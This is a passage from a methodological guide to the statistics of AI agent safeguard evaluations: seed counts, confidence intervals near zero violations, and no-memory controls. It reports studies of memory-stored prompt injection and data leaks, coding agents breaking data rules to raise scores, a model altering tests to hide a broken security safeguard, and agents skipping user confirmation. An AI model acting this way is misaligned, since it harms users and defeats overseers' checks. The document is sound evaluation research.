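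### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

A paper on the invented safeguard could truthfully report that guarded memory "did not differ significantly" from the no-memory control (p = 0.08). The interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 6.4 extra leaks per hundred requests, so guarded memory could still add 6. A hurried reader would miss this and conclude that the safeguard removes the risk from memory.

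Treating "no significant difference" as evidence of equal safety rewards poor experiments. Noise can hide a real difference, so a team that wants to show an improvement has a reason to make more runs, while a team that wants to show that its safeguard is as safe as having no memory benefits from the noise. The confidence interval is twice as wide with three runs as with five, which makes "no significant difference" even easier to obtain.

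To claim that two arms are practically equal, researchers have to name in advance the largest difference they would tolerate and show that the interval stays below it. In the earlier example, the medical practice could accept 2 extra leaks per hundred requests but not 3, so the upper end of the interval would have to be below 3. If guarded memory were exactly as safe as no memory, ten runs per arm would achieve this about 80% of the time. If guarded memory caused 2 extra leaks per hundred requests, an acceptable number, ten runs per arm would usually fail to show that the number is below 3.

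A significant result can also mislead. With the spreads in the example and five runs per arm, the observed difference between guarded memory and no memory has to exceed about 3.4 violations to be significant. If the true difference is 3, every significant estimate is too high. About 39% of such studies would reach significance, and their average estimate would be 4.4. With only the first three runs and their spreads, the threshold is 6.8, more than twice the true difference. Readers who see only the significant studies will think the effect is larger than it is.

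### Reporting the best run

If three runs of the same arm differ only by chance, the best of them will on average be 0.85 standard deviations better than the arm's true mean. The best of five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations better, and the best of ten 1.54. The guarded arm's standard deviation was 2.7 violations, so its best run out of three would typically have 2.3 fewer violations than the arm's true mean. In the table of five runs, the best guarded run had 9 violations and the mean was 13.

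This matters most when researchers treat the arms differently. If two arms are identical and a team reports the best of three runs for its own but a single run for the other, its own arm will win three times out of four. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of agents that learn to play Atari games, describes seed selection as a potential source of bias and warns that researchers can run into the multiple-comparisons problem without knowing it. Someone who dislikes a filter's result on one seed, suspects a glitch and tries again has already selected a run. Someone who develops a safeguard on seed 3 and keeps that run in the final average has also done so.

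### What 584 runs on one task revealed

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how often small comparisons of agents go wrong. They measured the quality of programs written by coding agents, so the numbers don't carry over to violation rates, but the problem of comparing two noisy arms is the same. Each agent received a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and could run 40 counted experiments to improve it. The researchers then scored the final program on a million flights the agent had never seen, using the AUC, which is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.7148.

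The 584 runs came in three stages. In the first, six agents ran on six hosted models, usually three times per pairing. In the second, three of the agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) ran on two models under fixed settings, 52 times for each of the six pairings. In the third, the same three agents ran 52 times each on GLM-5.3, a larger relative of one of those models.

In the second stage, the mean scores of the six pairings spanned 0.0095, while runs of a single pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107. Chance variation in a single run therefore typically affected the score more than the choice of agent and model did. The researchers then compared the average of every possible set of three runs from one pairing with that of every possible set of three from another pairing on the same model. The pairing with the lower overall mean had the higher three-run average 28% to 44% of the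 time, so for the closest pairings a three-run comparison was little better than chance.

Those percentages are about what theory predicts. If two arms differ by $\delta$ and each has $n$ runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, the worse arm leads with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With the widest gap between two agents on the same second-stage model, 0.0053, and three runs each, this gives roughly 28%.

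At this level of noise, telling two agents apart on one model takes the 39 to 113 runs per arm given earlier. The first stage used three runs per agent, and its results looked much as they would have if the agents were equal. For four of the six models, the best and worst agents' averages differed by about as much as a single agent's best and worst runs.

The large experiment could detect differences that were big enough. For example, GLM-5.3 beat the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash by 0.0091, which is 7.1 standard errors. But with only one run of each model, Flash would have won 28% of the time.

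Repeating a task a few times did help to raise scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took three attempts, discarded any that broke the rules and kept the one that did best on a separate evaluation set. This raised the median score by 0.0081 (95% interval 0.0063 to 0.0098), and using ten attempts raised it by 0.0136. With three attempts, GLM-5.3 Flash reached a median of 0.7473, almost the same as a single attempt by GLM-5.3 (0.7482), which cost about fifteen times as much per run at list prices.

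Selection works here because anyone can score a finished program with very little noise and keep using it. Nobody can reuse an office assistant's best run, but a company could build several memories, test each one and deploy the safest. It would need new runs to estimate how safe the chosen memory is.

Ten of the 312 second-stage runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Five of the ten trained on a labelled file meant only for evaluation, and the other five computed features from the batch of flights they were supposed to score. Discarding all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the spread between the pairings' means.

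Rare runs like these can also distort a small comparison. In four of its 52 runs on GLM-5.3 Flash, Hermes trained on the evaluation file. A sample of three would include at least one of those runs about one time in five. One such run would typically raise the three-run average by 0.016 or more, which is more than the whole spread between pairings. A team that didn't check for violations would probably conclude that it had found a better agent.

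Even the large sample measured performance only on the first year's flights, and more runs on those flights would not have shown how the results changed the following year. On a million flights from that following year, the compliant programs kept about a third of their gain over the starting program, and the spread between pairings shrank from 0.0095 to 0.0021.

### Earlier lessons from reinforcement learning

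Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, ran into these problems years before language-model agents existed. In that field, a run usually means training an agent from scratch, so its result also depends on chance during training.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, with a p-value of 0.0016. There are 126 ways to split ten runs like this, and some will differ by chance, so this split shows that such a difference can occur but not how often. Most of the earlier papers they surveyed used between three and nine runs. Two reported only the top two, three or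 five runs.

*How Many Random Seeds?* also compared two sets of five runs from the same program. Welch's test gave p = 0.031, so a reader would take them for two different algorithms. The paper then measured how often such false differences appear by repeatedly comparing random groups drawn from 42 runs of one algorithm. With small groups, the bootstrap test found a false difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%, while Welch's test was only slightly above 5%. The paper recommends Welch's test and advises against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

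The same paper also gives an example of a missed difference. Two variants of an algorithm averaged 3,523 and 4,905 over five runs each, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1. The researchers calculated a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size with five runs each. With ten runs each, the test gave p = 0.0037.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues studied a benchmark of 26 Atari games on which most papers had used three or five runs. They ran five published algorithms 100 times each and drew smaller samples from the results. The median scores that papers usually reported required 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. On other benchmarks, several algorithms published as improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen task.

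One reversal came from selecting high scores. The published results put the algorithm CURL ahead of an older one, DER, but CURL's scoring involved taking a maximum, while DER's score was an average from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in CURL's way, DER was far ahead of CURL.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting confidence intervals, publishing the score of every run, and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Safeguard studies can adopt the first two suggestions, but the third can hide violations. If an agent breaks a rule in 22% of episodes, all the violations fall in a quarter that the interquartile mean drops, so the reported violation rate is zero.

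### How many seeds recent studies use

Small numbers of runs are still common. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, found a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. With that much variation, establishing a 2-point gain takes about 99 seeds per arm, but "almost nobody runs a hundred seeds", the paper adds. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka note that MLE-bench, a benchmark for machine-learning agents, calls for at least three seeds.

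*MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of five cooperating agents with a simpler system on 100 questions about Korean policy reports, generating every answer three times. The comparison did not involve a safeguard. The team's answers were more complete, by 0.226 on a scale from 0 to 2 (95% interval 0.115 to 0.344). Its advantage in correctness was 0.060 when the judge could see the system's working, −0.010 when the judge saw only the answers, and −0.118 when a different language model wrote the answers. Thirty repetitions with a single way of grading could have given a very precise estimate of any one of these numbers without revealing the change of sign.

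Many comparisons use five runs. *MemGuard*, which does so and includes an agent without memory, reports gains in task success of 2.4 to 3.5 points over the strongest earlier memory method on terminal and software tasks. If its runs varied as much as those of the median configuration in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a gain of 2.4 points would have a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 4.6. That result would be weak evidence on its own, but *MemGuard* did best in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, which would be very unlikely to happen by luck if the method had no advantage.

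*SciLENS* (2026), on agents that search for scientific evidence, reports the mean and standard deviation over five runs. Its significance tests compare systems task by task, with a correction for using six benchmarks. This avoids the minimum p-value of 0.0625 that applies when testing only five pairs of runs. The standard deviation therefore measures how much results vary between runs on the same tasks, while the p-value mainly concerns whether the difference between systems would hold on new tasks.

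The same number of seeds can also capture different kinds of variation. In *SciLENS*, a new seed changes how the agent samples its words. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses five seeds by default and up to 24 in some experiments, and each new seed also changes the tasks and the arrangement of the agents. Its results vary for more reasons, but they are better evidence about new situations.

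*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) used ten seeds to test a safeguard that stops an agent from acting on stale or corrupted memories. This was practical because the experiment is a simulation without a language model, with 4,000 test episodes per seed. The simulated agent took unsafe actions in 41.2% of episodes when it trusted its most plausible reading of the evidence, and in 2.6% with the safeguard. A simpler method that made one random check reached 4.8%. The main tables report only means, but each figure is based on 40,000 episodes, so chance variation among episodes alone would move the 4.8% and 2.6% figures by only about 0.1 percentage points. The difference between them is therefore reliable within the simulation, regardless of how many seeds a test with a real agent would need.

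Some safeguard papers give no measure of spread in their main results. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares defenses against instructions hidden in the text that an agent reads. Against attacks that adapted to each defense, the paper's detector lowered the attack success rate on one benchmark from 52.5% to 8.0%. Two rival defenses reached 7.8% and 6.1%. Readers can safely believe the large drop, but they can't tell from the table whether the three best defenses would rank in the same order in a second run.

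## When violations are rare or absent

Suppose the medical practice switches to a stricter safeguard, and the office assistant with guarded memory completes all five runs of the 100 tasks without a violation. The mean and standard deviation are both zero, so a paper in the usual format would print 0.0 ± 0.0. The t and bootstrap intervals would also have zero width. The agent could still break the rule occasionally, because an agent that leaks private information in one request out of 500 on average would get through 500 episodes without a leak 37% of the time.

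A t interval also works poorly when there is only one violation. If the five runs had 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 violations, the 95% interval would run from −0.4 to 0.8 per 100 tasks, even though a violation rate can't be negative. Medical researchers have the same problem with rare side effects. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out that the common approximate methods don't work when a study finds no adverse events, and that such studies often report no interval.

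### The rule of three

If an agent breaks the rule with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent episodes, the chance of seeing no violations is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. The result is the rule of three, which works well for more than about 30 episodes. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read about a complication rate of zero. For smaller samples, solving the equation exactly is better. For example, a monitor that raises no false alarms in 25 control sessions could still have a false-alarm rate of 11%.

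For the assistant's 500 clean episodes, the upper limit on the violation rate is 3/500, or 0.6%. This limit applies to the fixed benchmark, provided that random variation is independent across episodes. For new tasks, the limit can be as high as 3/100, or 3%, because repeating a task may add no information. Measuring how much the repeats added would require at least a few violations, so 3% is the safer figure to report.

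With memory, even the 0.6% may be too low, because one bad note can affect a whole run. If five builds are all clean, up to 45% of all builds could still contain such a note, at 95% confidence (0.55⁵ is about 0.05). If those bad builds led to violations in 20% of episodes, the long-run violation rate could be 9%.

The state of the server can have a similar effect. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested whether agents act on malicious instructions stored in their memory. With the same weights and prompts, one model did so in all 60 episodes after one start of the server software and in none of 5 after another. Someone who had tested it only after the second start could have collected hundreds of episodes without a violation and calculated a very low upper limit on the violation rate.

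### How much a clean result is worth

Zero violations can be good evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result, meaning one with no violations, favors one violation rate over another twice as high. On a benchmark of 520 independent prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps distinguish those rates. Kaur concludes that ordinary benchmarks can provide good evidence about common harms but not about very rare ones. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 episodes, there is a 61% chance that a test of 5,000 episodes will show no violations.

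The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a count of zero. If the grader misses half of all leaks, the assistant's upper limit doubles from 0.6% to 1.2%. Conversely, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of clean episodes would produce about five false violations in 500 episodes, which could easily outnumber the real ones.

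An agent also needs an opportunity to break the rule. In Leong's main experiment, three models sent no sensitive documents to the attacker in 40 episodes each, which gives an upper limit of 8.8% on each model's leak rate. But the final request asked only for a draft, and the models sent hardly any email. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, they leaked in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 episodes. An earlier test of 21 models found no leaks in 210 episodes, for an upper limit of 1.4%, but the agents had no malicious document to retrieve. When Leong added one, the four Gemini models from that test each leaked in between 1 and 10 of 10 episodes. Both limits were calculated correctly, but they apply only to the conditions tested.

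A safeguard can reduce violations just by stopping the agent from acting, which can be detected by counting the agent's actions. *NOMOS* (2026) tests a safeguard that turns written company policies into automatic checks on an agent's actions, and reports both violations and writes, the actions that change records. On retail tasks, violations fell from 188 in 456 simulated conversations without the safeguard to 40 in 456 with it. Writes per conversation hardly changed (1.34 without the safeguard and 1.28 with it), so the safeguard didn't work by stopping the agent from acting. On airline tasks, writes fell from 1.41 to 0.46 per conversation, but two thirds of the original writes had been violations, and the agent completed more tasks with the safeguard than without it.

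### Intervals that work near zero

The usual interval for a rate is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a normal distribution. When $\hat p$ is zero, the estimated standard error is also zero, so the interval contains only zero.

The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate $p$ instead of the observed one. It contains every $p$ that satisfies

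$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

with $z$ = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Squaring both sides and solving for $p$ gives the two ends:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With no violations, the interval runs from 0 to $z^2/(n+z^2)$.

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities without a normal approximation. Its upper end is the rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a 2.5% probability, and its lower end is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would have a 2.5% probability. The table compares the three methods for one run of 100 tasks.

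| Violations in 100 tasks | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 3 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% | 4.9% to 17.6% |

The upper limits in the first row exceed the 3% given by the rule of three because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, while the rule of three allows the full 5% at the upper end.

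Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals also fell short. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones came close to 95% at every size, while exact intervals were wider than necessary.

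The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all success rates. The normal interval is much worse near zero, where violation rates in safeguard studies often fall. If an agent's true violation rate is 1%, 37% of 100-task runs have no violations, and the normal interval for each of those runs has zero width. Across all runs, the normal interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time, compared with 92% for the Wilson interval and 98% for the exact interval.

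Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, gave similar advice for small samples and warned that textbook rules for when to use the normal interval are misleading. For a claim that an agent is safe, though, it is reasonable to accept the exact interval's extra width in return for its guaranteed coverage.

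The Bayesian method starts with a distribution over possible rates and updates it with the results. If all rates are equally plausible at first, zero violations in 100 tasks give a 95% interval from 0.03% to 3.6%. The interval always leaves out the lowest 2.5% of the distribution, so a lower end above zero isn't evidence that violations occur. The method is most useful when observations come in groups. In simulations with groups of related questions, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every size.

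Readers can't calculate any of these intervals from a percentage alone. Kaur's example is the Claude 2 model card, which reported a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact interval is 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response. For the office assistant, "0 violations in 500 episodes (100 tasks, five runs)" would give readers the counts they need.

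### Comparing two arms

Putting an upper limit on one arm's violation rate is easier than showing that it is lower than another's. Suppose each arm has 40 independent episodes, with no violations under guarded memory and five under unguarded memory. Fisher's exact test asks how likely such a split would be if the safeguard made no difference. In that case, the five violations could have fallen in any of the 80 episodes, and the probability that all of them fell in the unguarded arm is

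$$\binom{40}{5}\Big/\binom{80}{5} = 0.027$$

Doubling this probability to allow for the opposite result gives a p-value of 0.055, just above the usual threshold. With six violations against none, the p-value is 0.026. Running more episodes doesn't reduce the number of violations needed, because five against none are never significant in equal arms of 25 or more. If both arms attempt the same tasks once each, a paired test gives similar p-values of 0.063 for five violations against none and 0.031 for six.

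To detect a safeguard that removes every violation, the unguarded arm has to produce at least six violations. If its true rate is 10%, 40 episodes will produce four on average, and six or more only 21% of the time. Leong used 40 episodes per condition and acknowledges this limit, reporting a power of 0.21 for detecting 0% against 10% and 0.84 for 0% against 20%. That was enough for Leong's results, because nearly all the differences were either below 3 percentage points or above 97, but a defence with a moderate effect would probably have appeared ineffective.

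If the violation rate is 10% without the safeguard and 0% with it, Fisher's test needs 78 episodes per arm to detect the difference with 80% power. The planning formula based on the normal approximation gives 71, but with that many episodes Fisher's test has only 73% power. When the unguarded rate is lower, each arm needs enough episodes to produce about eight expected violations without the safeguard, which is roughly 800 at a rate of 1% and 8,000 at 0.1%.

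Most safeguards don't remove every violation, and detecting a partial reduction takes far more episodes. Kaur calculates that showing a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes 4,670 prompts per arm. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the power is about 23%, even with a one-sided test.

### Harder test sets

Experimenters can reduce the number of episodes they need by choosing tasks that provoke more violations. If the assistant breaks the rule on 2% of ordinary requests, showing that a safeguard halves this rate takes about 2,300 episodes per arm. On harder requests with a violation rate of 20%, showing the same proportional reduction takes about 200 episodes per arm.

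Selecting inputs that caused violations in a pilot, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, can bias the results. An agent that failed on a task once may have failed by chance and will often do better the next time, so the pilot episodes shouldn't count toward the final score. Choosing tasks on which agents with memory failed also favors the no-memory control, because the set leaves out tasks on which only an agent without memory would fail. Experimenters can avoid this by choosing tasks for a feature known in advance, such as patients with similar names.

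Stricter grading can also raise the violation rate, for example by counting private details in a draft that the assistant never sends. This gives more violations to compare, but the study measures a different event. A safeguard that prevents careless drafts may not prevent leaks equally well.

A harder test set doesn't measure the violation rate in daily use. Kaur shows that without an assumption linking test requests to real ones, even a test with no violations puts no upper limit on the real rate, because all the violations could come from requests the test hardly covers. Kaur also compared the text of two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. They may still resemble real attacks, but a comparison with ordinary queries can't show whether they do.

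If the practice knows how common each kind of request is, it can combine the results. Suppose 2% of its requests involve patients with similar names, and the safeguard lowers the violation rate on those requests from 40% to 10%. This prevents 0.6 violations per 100 requests overall. If the experimenters tested the other 98% with only 100 tasks and saw no violations, the true rate for those requests could still be 3%. Ordinary requests could cause almost three violations per 100 requests overall, several times as many as the safeguard prevents.

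## How a no-memory control is built and what it isolates

The invented office assistant broke the privacy rule on 10 of 100 tasks without memory and on 22 with unguarded memory. Memory explains the difference of 12 only if the two arms were otherwise the same. An agent without memory can easily end up with a different prompt, step limit or set of tasks as well.

### What to remove and what to keep

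A no-memory control carries nothing over from earlier tasks. It keeps the history of the current task and uses the same model, tools, prompt, budget and task order as the other arms. Jarmak warns that a comparison that also changes the prompt or the token budget measures "an unspecified bundle of changes".

In *When Does Memory Help?*, all arms had the same harness, tools, temperature and prompt, apart from the block of text that held the memories. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, loaded the agent's notes into a fresh session automatically and gave it no tool for searching or writing memory, so the arms differed only in the text of the notes. Keeping everything else the same is harder when the agent looks things up with a memory tool. If the experimenters remove the tool but leave the instruction to use it, the agent may waste steps looking for it, and if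 they delete the instruction too, the prompts differ. They can instead keep the tool and have it return nothing, though the agent will still spend some steps on fruitless searches.

Earlier tasks can also leave traces outside the memory. If the assistant's replies to Patient A stay in the sent-mail folder, an agent without memory can find them with an ordinary email search and leak them. Experimenters therefore have to reset the environment between tasks or state that they did not. *When Does Memory Help?* had this problem in early tests. A user told the agent about an agreed refund and asked it not to act yet, and a later episode tested whether it remembered the amount. Some agents paid the refund immediately, so the later episode counted as a success before it began. The study then counted a success only if the required change happened during the later episode. It also checked automatically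 that the necessary facts appeared nowhere in the later task's text or starting data. In the pilot, the agent without memory succeeded on none of the tasks that depended on earlier facts and on 83% to 100% of the others, which is good evidence that nothing leaked. A safeguard study could run a similar check by planting unique strings in earlier tasks and confirming that the no-memory agent never repeats one.

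Researchers also have to say what counts as one task. In *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared their company's memory product with an arm that had "no external memory". The tasks were chains of steps, such as physics problems in which later steps need earlier results, and that arm kept every earlier step in its prompt. It is a no-memory control if a whole chain counts as one task, but not if each step does, because it then has a full record of the earlier tasks. The study therefore compared two ways of keeping information, and the arm solved 9 of the 20 physics problems while the product solved 12.

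The guarded and unguarded memory arms also need to use the same task orders. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) attributes a standard deviation of 1.8 points to task order and 1.1 to the model's sampling. If the two arms used different orders, variation from task order, the larger of the two sources of noise, would affect the measured difference between them.

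Memory can't help or hurt performance on a task if the store contains nothing relevant. Jarmak therefore recommends basing the main comparison on tasks that have a relevant record and reporting the full set separately. In Jarmak's own benchmark, one task passed every check in advance, but the agent worked on it for 41 turns without calling the tool under test, so the result provided no information about the tool. Researchers who drop such tasks should set the exclusion rule before they see which arm did better.

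A control can also remove one kind of memory at a time. In *AgenticSTS* (2026), agents play the card game Slay the Spire 2, and researchers can switch kinds of memory on and off while the prompts, stored records and scored games stay the same. In 50 games, a library of skills made the largest difference, but that was too few to be sure.

### Step limits and other budgets

An added component can appear to help because the agent that has it is allowed to work longer. *StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a manager to data-analysis agents, a second model that tracks the agent's intermediate results and warns it when one has gone out of date. StateGuard manages information within a task, not memory across tasks, but the comparison also runs the same agent with and without an added component. A warning may make the agent redo some work, so Liao and colleagues raised its step limit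 on two of their three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Step limit without StateGuard | Step limit with StateGuard | StateGuard runs within the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongDS | 40 per question | 40 per question | same limit |
| DABstep | 10 | 15 | 78.6% |
| DAComp-DE | 50 | 60 | 83.3% (building pipelines), 90.0% (changing them) |

Liao and colleagues conclude from the last column that the higher limits mainly gave the agent room to recover from errors. But with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent, StateGuard raised the number of DABstep tasks solved from 156 to 176 out of 450. If 21.4% of the StateGuard runs, or about 96, went past the tenth step, the extra steps could account for all 20 additional successes. Also giving the agent 15 steps without StateGuard would have shown whether they did.

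The evidence from LongDS is stronger because the limits were equal. In a matched run over all 2,225 questions, StateGuard raised accuracy by 9.4 points (95% interval 1.7 to 14.1). But the manager also made about 134 model calls per task, which the step limit doesn't count. To test whether extra calls alone would improve accuracy, Liao and colleagues used an untrained manager that could keep notes in any form. Accuracy was 43.2% with this manager, slightly below the 44.5% for the agent alone. It was 47.5% with an untrained manager that followed StateGuard's rules and 54.1% with the trained manager.

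A higher step limit can raise or lower violation rates. More steps give an agent more chances to break the rule, and an agent that runs out of steps before sending an email can't leak anything in it. An agent without memory may need extra steps to look things up again, so a tight limit could make it seem safer than it is. All arms should have the same limit, and the paper should report how often each arm reached it.

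The arms don't have to use equal amounts of their budgets, because one benefit of memory is saving steps. On a stream of 2,294 software issues, *MemGuard* solved 2.96 percentage points more than an earlier memory method while taking 2.10 fewer steps on average, so extra steps can't explain its lead. On the simplest customer-support tasks in *When Does Memory Help?*, however, replaying all earlier conversations cost 2.7 times as much per episode as having no memory.

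Sometimes one arm can't run under the common settings. In Zhan and colleagues' study, a rival memory system called Mem0 didn't reach the final question on any of 20 search tasks. After they limited the size of each record Mem0 wrote, it answered 3 of the 20 correctly. No other system had this limit, so Zhan and colleagues mark the result as an exception and publish both runs.

### What each comparison measures

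The three arms of the invented experiment allow three comparisons. A fourth arm, the oracle, uses the same memory as the guarded arm, but the experimenters remove exactly the harmful records, using labels that no real safeguard would have. Suppose the oracle arm has 11 violations per 100 tasks.

| Comparison | Difference in violations | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded minus no memory | +12 | Effect of memory without a safeguard |
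| Guarded minus unguarded | −9 | Effect of the safeguard |
| Guarded minus no memory | +3 | Effect of memory with the safeguard |
| Guarded minus oracle | +2 | Room for a better filter |

The safeguard prevented 9 of the 12 violations that memory added, or 75%, but this share is uncertain. Even if the 12 were exact, the interval for guarded minus no memory (−0.4 to 6.4) means that the safeguard might have prevented anywhere from about half of the added violations to all of them. The 12 also includes any effect of giving the model more text, whatever the text says. Placebo memory can separate that effect from the effect of the content.

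The difference in leaks between the guarded and no-memory runs shows whether the guarded store is worth keeping, but only when considered alongside task success. If the agent completes 60 tasks without memory and 78 with guarded memory, the practice gets 18 more completed tasks but also 3 more leaks. It had decided to accept 2 extra leaks but not 3, so it should switch the memory off or find a better safeguard. Memory doesn't always raise task success, and *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a case in which it eventually fell below the no-memory baseline.

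An oracle arm needs labels for the harmful records, which are easiest to get when the experimenters wrote the records themselves. *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) corrupted the information that determines whether a stored memory is still valid to use. An oracle restored the correct information in every case. In a separate set of cases, the corruption lowered accuracy on one question-answering benchmark by 40.5 points, and the repair recovered 39.2. On a second benchmark, scores fell by 30.6 points, and the repair recovered 26.2. These scores measure answers rather than violations, but a safeguard study could also find a loss that remains after repair and that a better filter would not remove.

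Jarmak recommends another arm, in which the agent receives the raw record of its earlier work instead of the notes it wrote about it. This separates the effect of having the information from the effect of rewriting it. Liang and colleagues used such an arm in an experiment on software tests. The agents first correctly repaired outdated tests, and were later given correct tests that had caught a broken security or data safeguard. Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault in 82.3% of episodes with its own notes, 0.8% with raw transcripts and 3.2% without memory. For this model, the harm came from the notes, so a safeguard that checks notes as the agent writes them would target the source of the harm.

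In *When Does Memory Help?*, the raw-record arm also made it possible to distinguish caution from forgetting. Claude Opus 4.8 could see every earlier conversation, yet it completed only 75% of a set of refund tasks that the main models completed every time. It quoted the right amounts but asked for a supervisor to confirm before paying.

### What goes unnoticed without the control

A study with only guarded and unguarded arms can make a safeguard look good for repairing harm that memory caused, so a worse memory makes the safeguard look better. If the invented assistant's memory were worse and led to 40 violations, and the safeguard still brought them down to 13, the reduction would be 27 instead of 9, but the practice would be no safer.

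Liang and colleagues' main experiment on permissions began with minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent usually wrote a note about this. The researchers then gave agents high-stakes tasks, such as a payment run, where they should have checked with the user first. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without checking in less than 1% of episodes. With the notes, it did so in 79% of everyday tasks and 81% of coding tasks. A safeguard that halved those rates would be an impressive result in a two-arm study, but the agent would still be about 40 times as likely to act unsafely as with no memory.

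The control can also show that memory accounts for only part of the unsafe behavior. On tasks where the agent had to apply a batch of decisions, one of them harmful, Claude Sonnet 5 acted unsafely in 33% of episodes without memory and 63% with notes. Even a perfect memory filter would leave the 33%, which needs a different kind of safeguard.

*MemEvoBench* also tested agents without memory. Their safety scores were significantly better, which supports the paper's conclusion that the memories caused the unsafe behavior, not the model's lack of knowledge.

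### Violations that rise without memory

An agent whose memory grows over months still needs a separate no-memory control, because its tasks may change over the same period. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on the mailbox of one employee of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The 1,867 emails ran from January 2000 to August 2001, as the volume of mail surged and its topics became more sensitive. The agent's violations increased over time, but so did those of NullMemory, the control that retrieves nothing, because the emails themselves had changed. The agents with memory did commit more violations than NullMemory, but the gap could also reflect the changing mix of emails, so it doesn't show whether a longer history makes memory more dangerous.

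Al-Tawaha and colleagues used the same 40 test requests, called probes, throughout and changed only the length of the history. They reset the agent, replayed the first 200 interactions of a stream to build its memory, froze a copy and tested it on the probes. The agent couldn't store anything from the probes, so testing didn't alter the memory. They then repeated the procedure with the first 400 interactions, the first 600 and so on.

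For each probe, they generated one reply with the retrieved memories and a matching reply without them, using the same model and settings. They called a violation memory-induced if it met three conditions:

1. The judge marked the reply with memory as unsafe.
2. The judge marked the NullMemory reply as safe.
3. The unsafe content could be traced to a retrieved record.

The memory-induced violation rate is the share of probes that meet all three conditions. The study measured it for eight memory designs on Enron mail and two invented streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one set in a medical practice and one in a university registrar's office. Of the three simplest designs, one keeps everything, one keeps only the latest items, and one retrieves old items by similarity. The other five (Generative Agents, MemoryBank, Self-Controlled Memory, MemGPT and MemTree) also write summaries.

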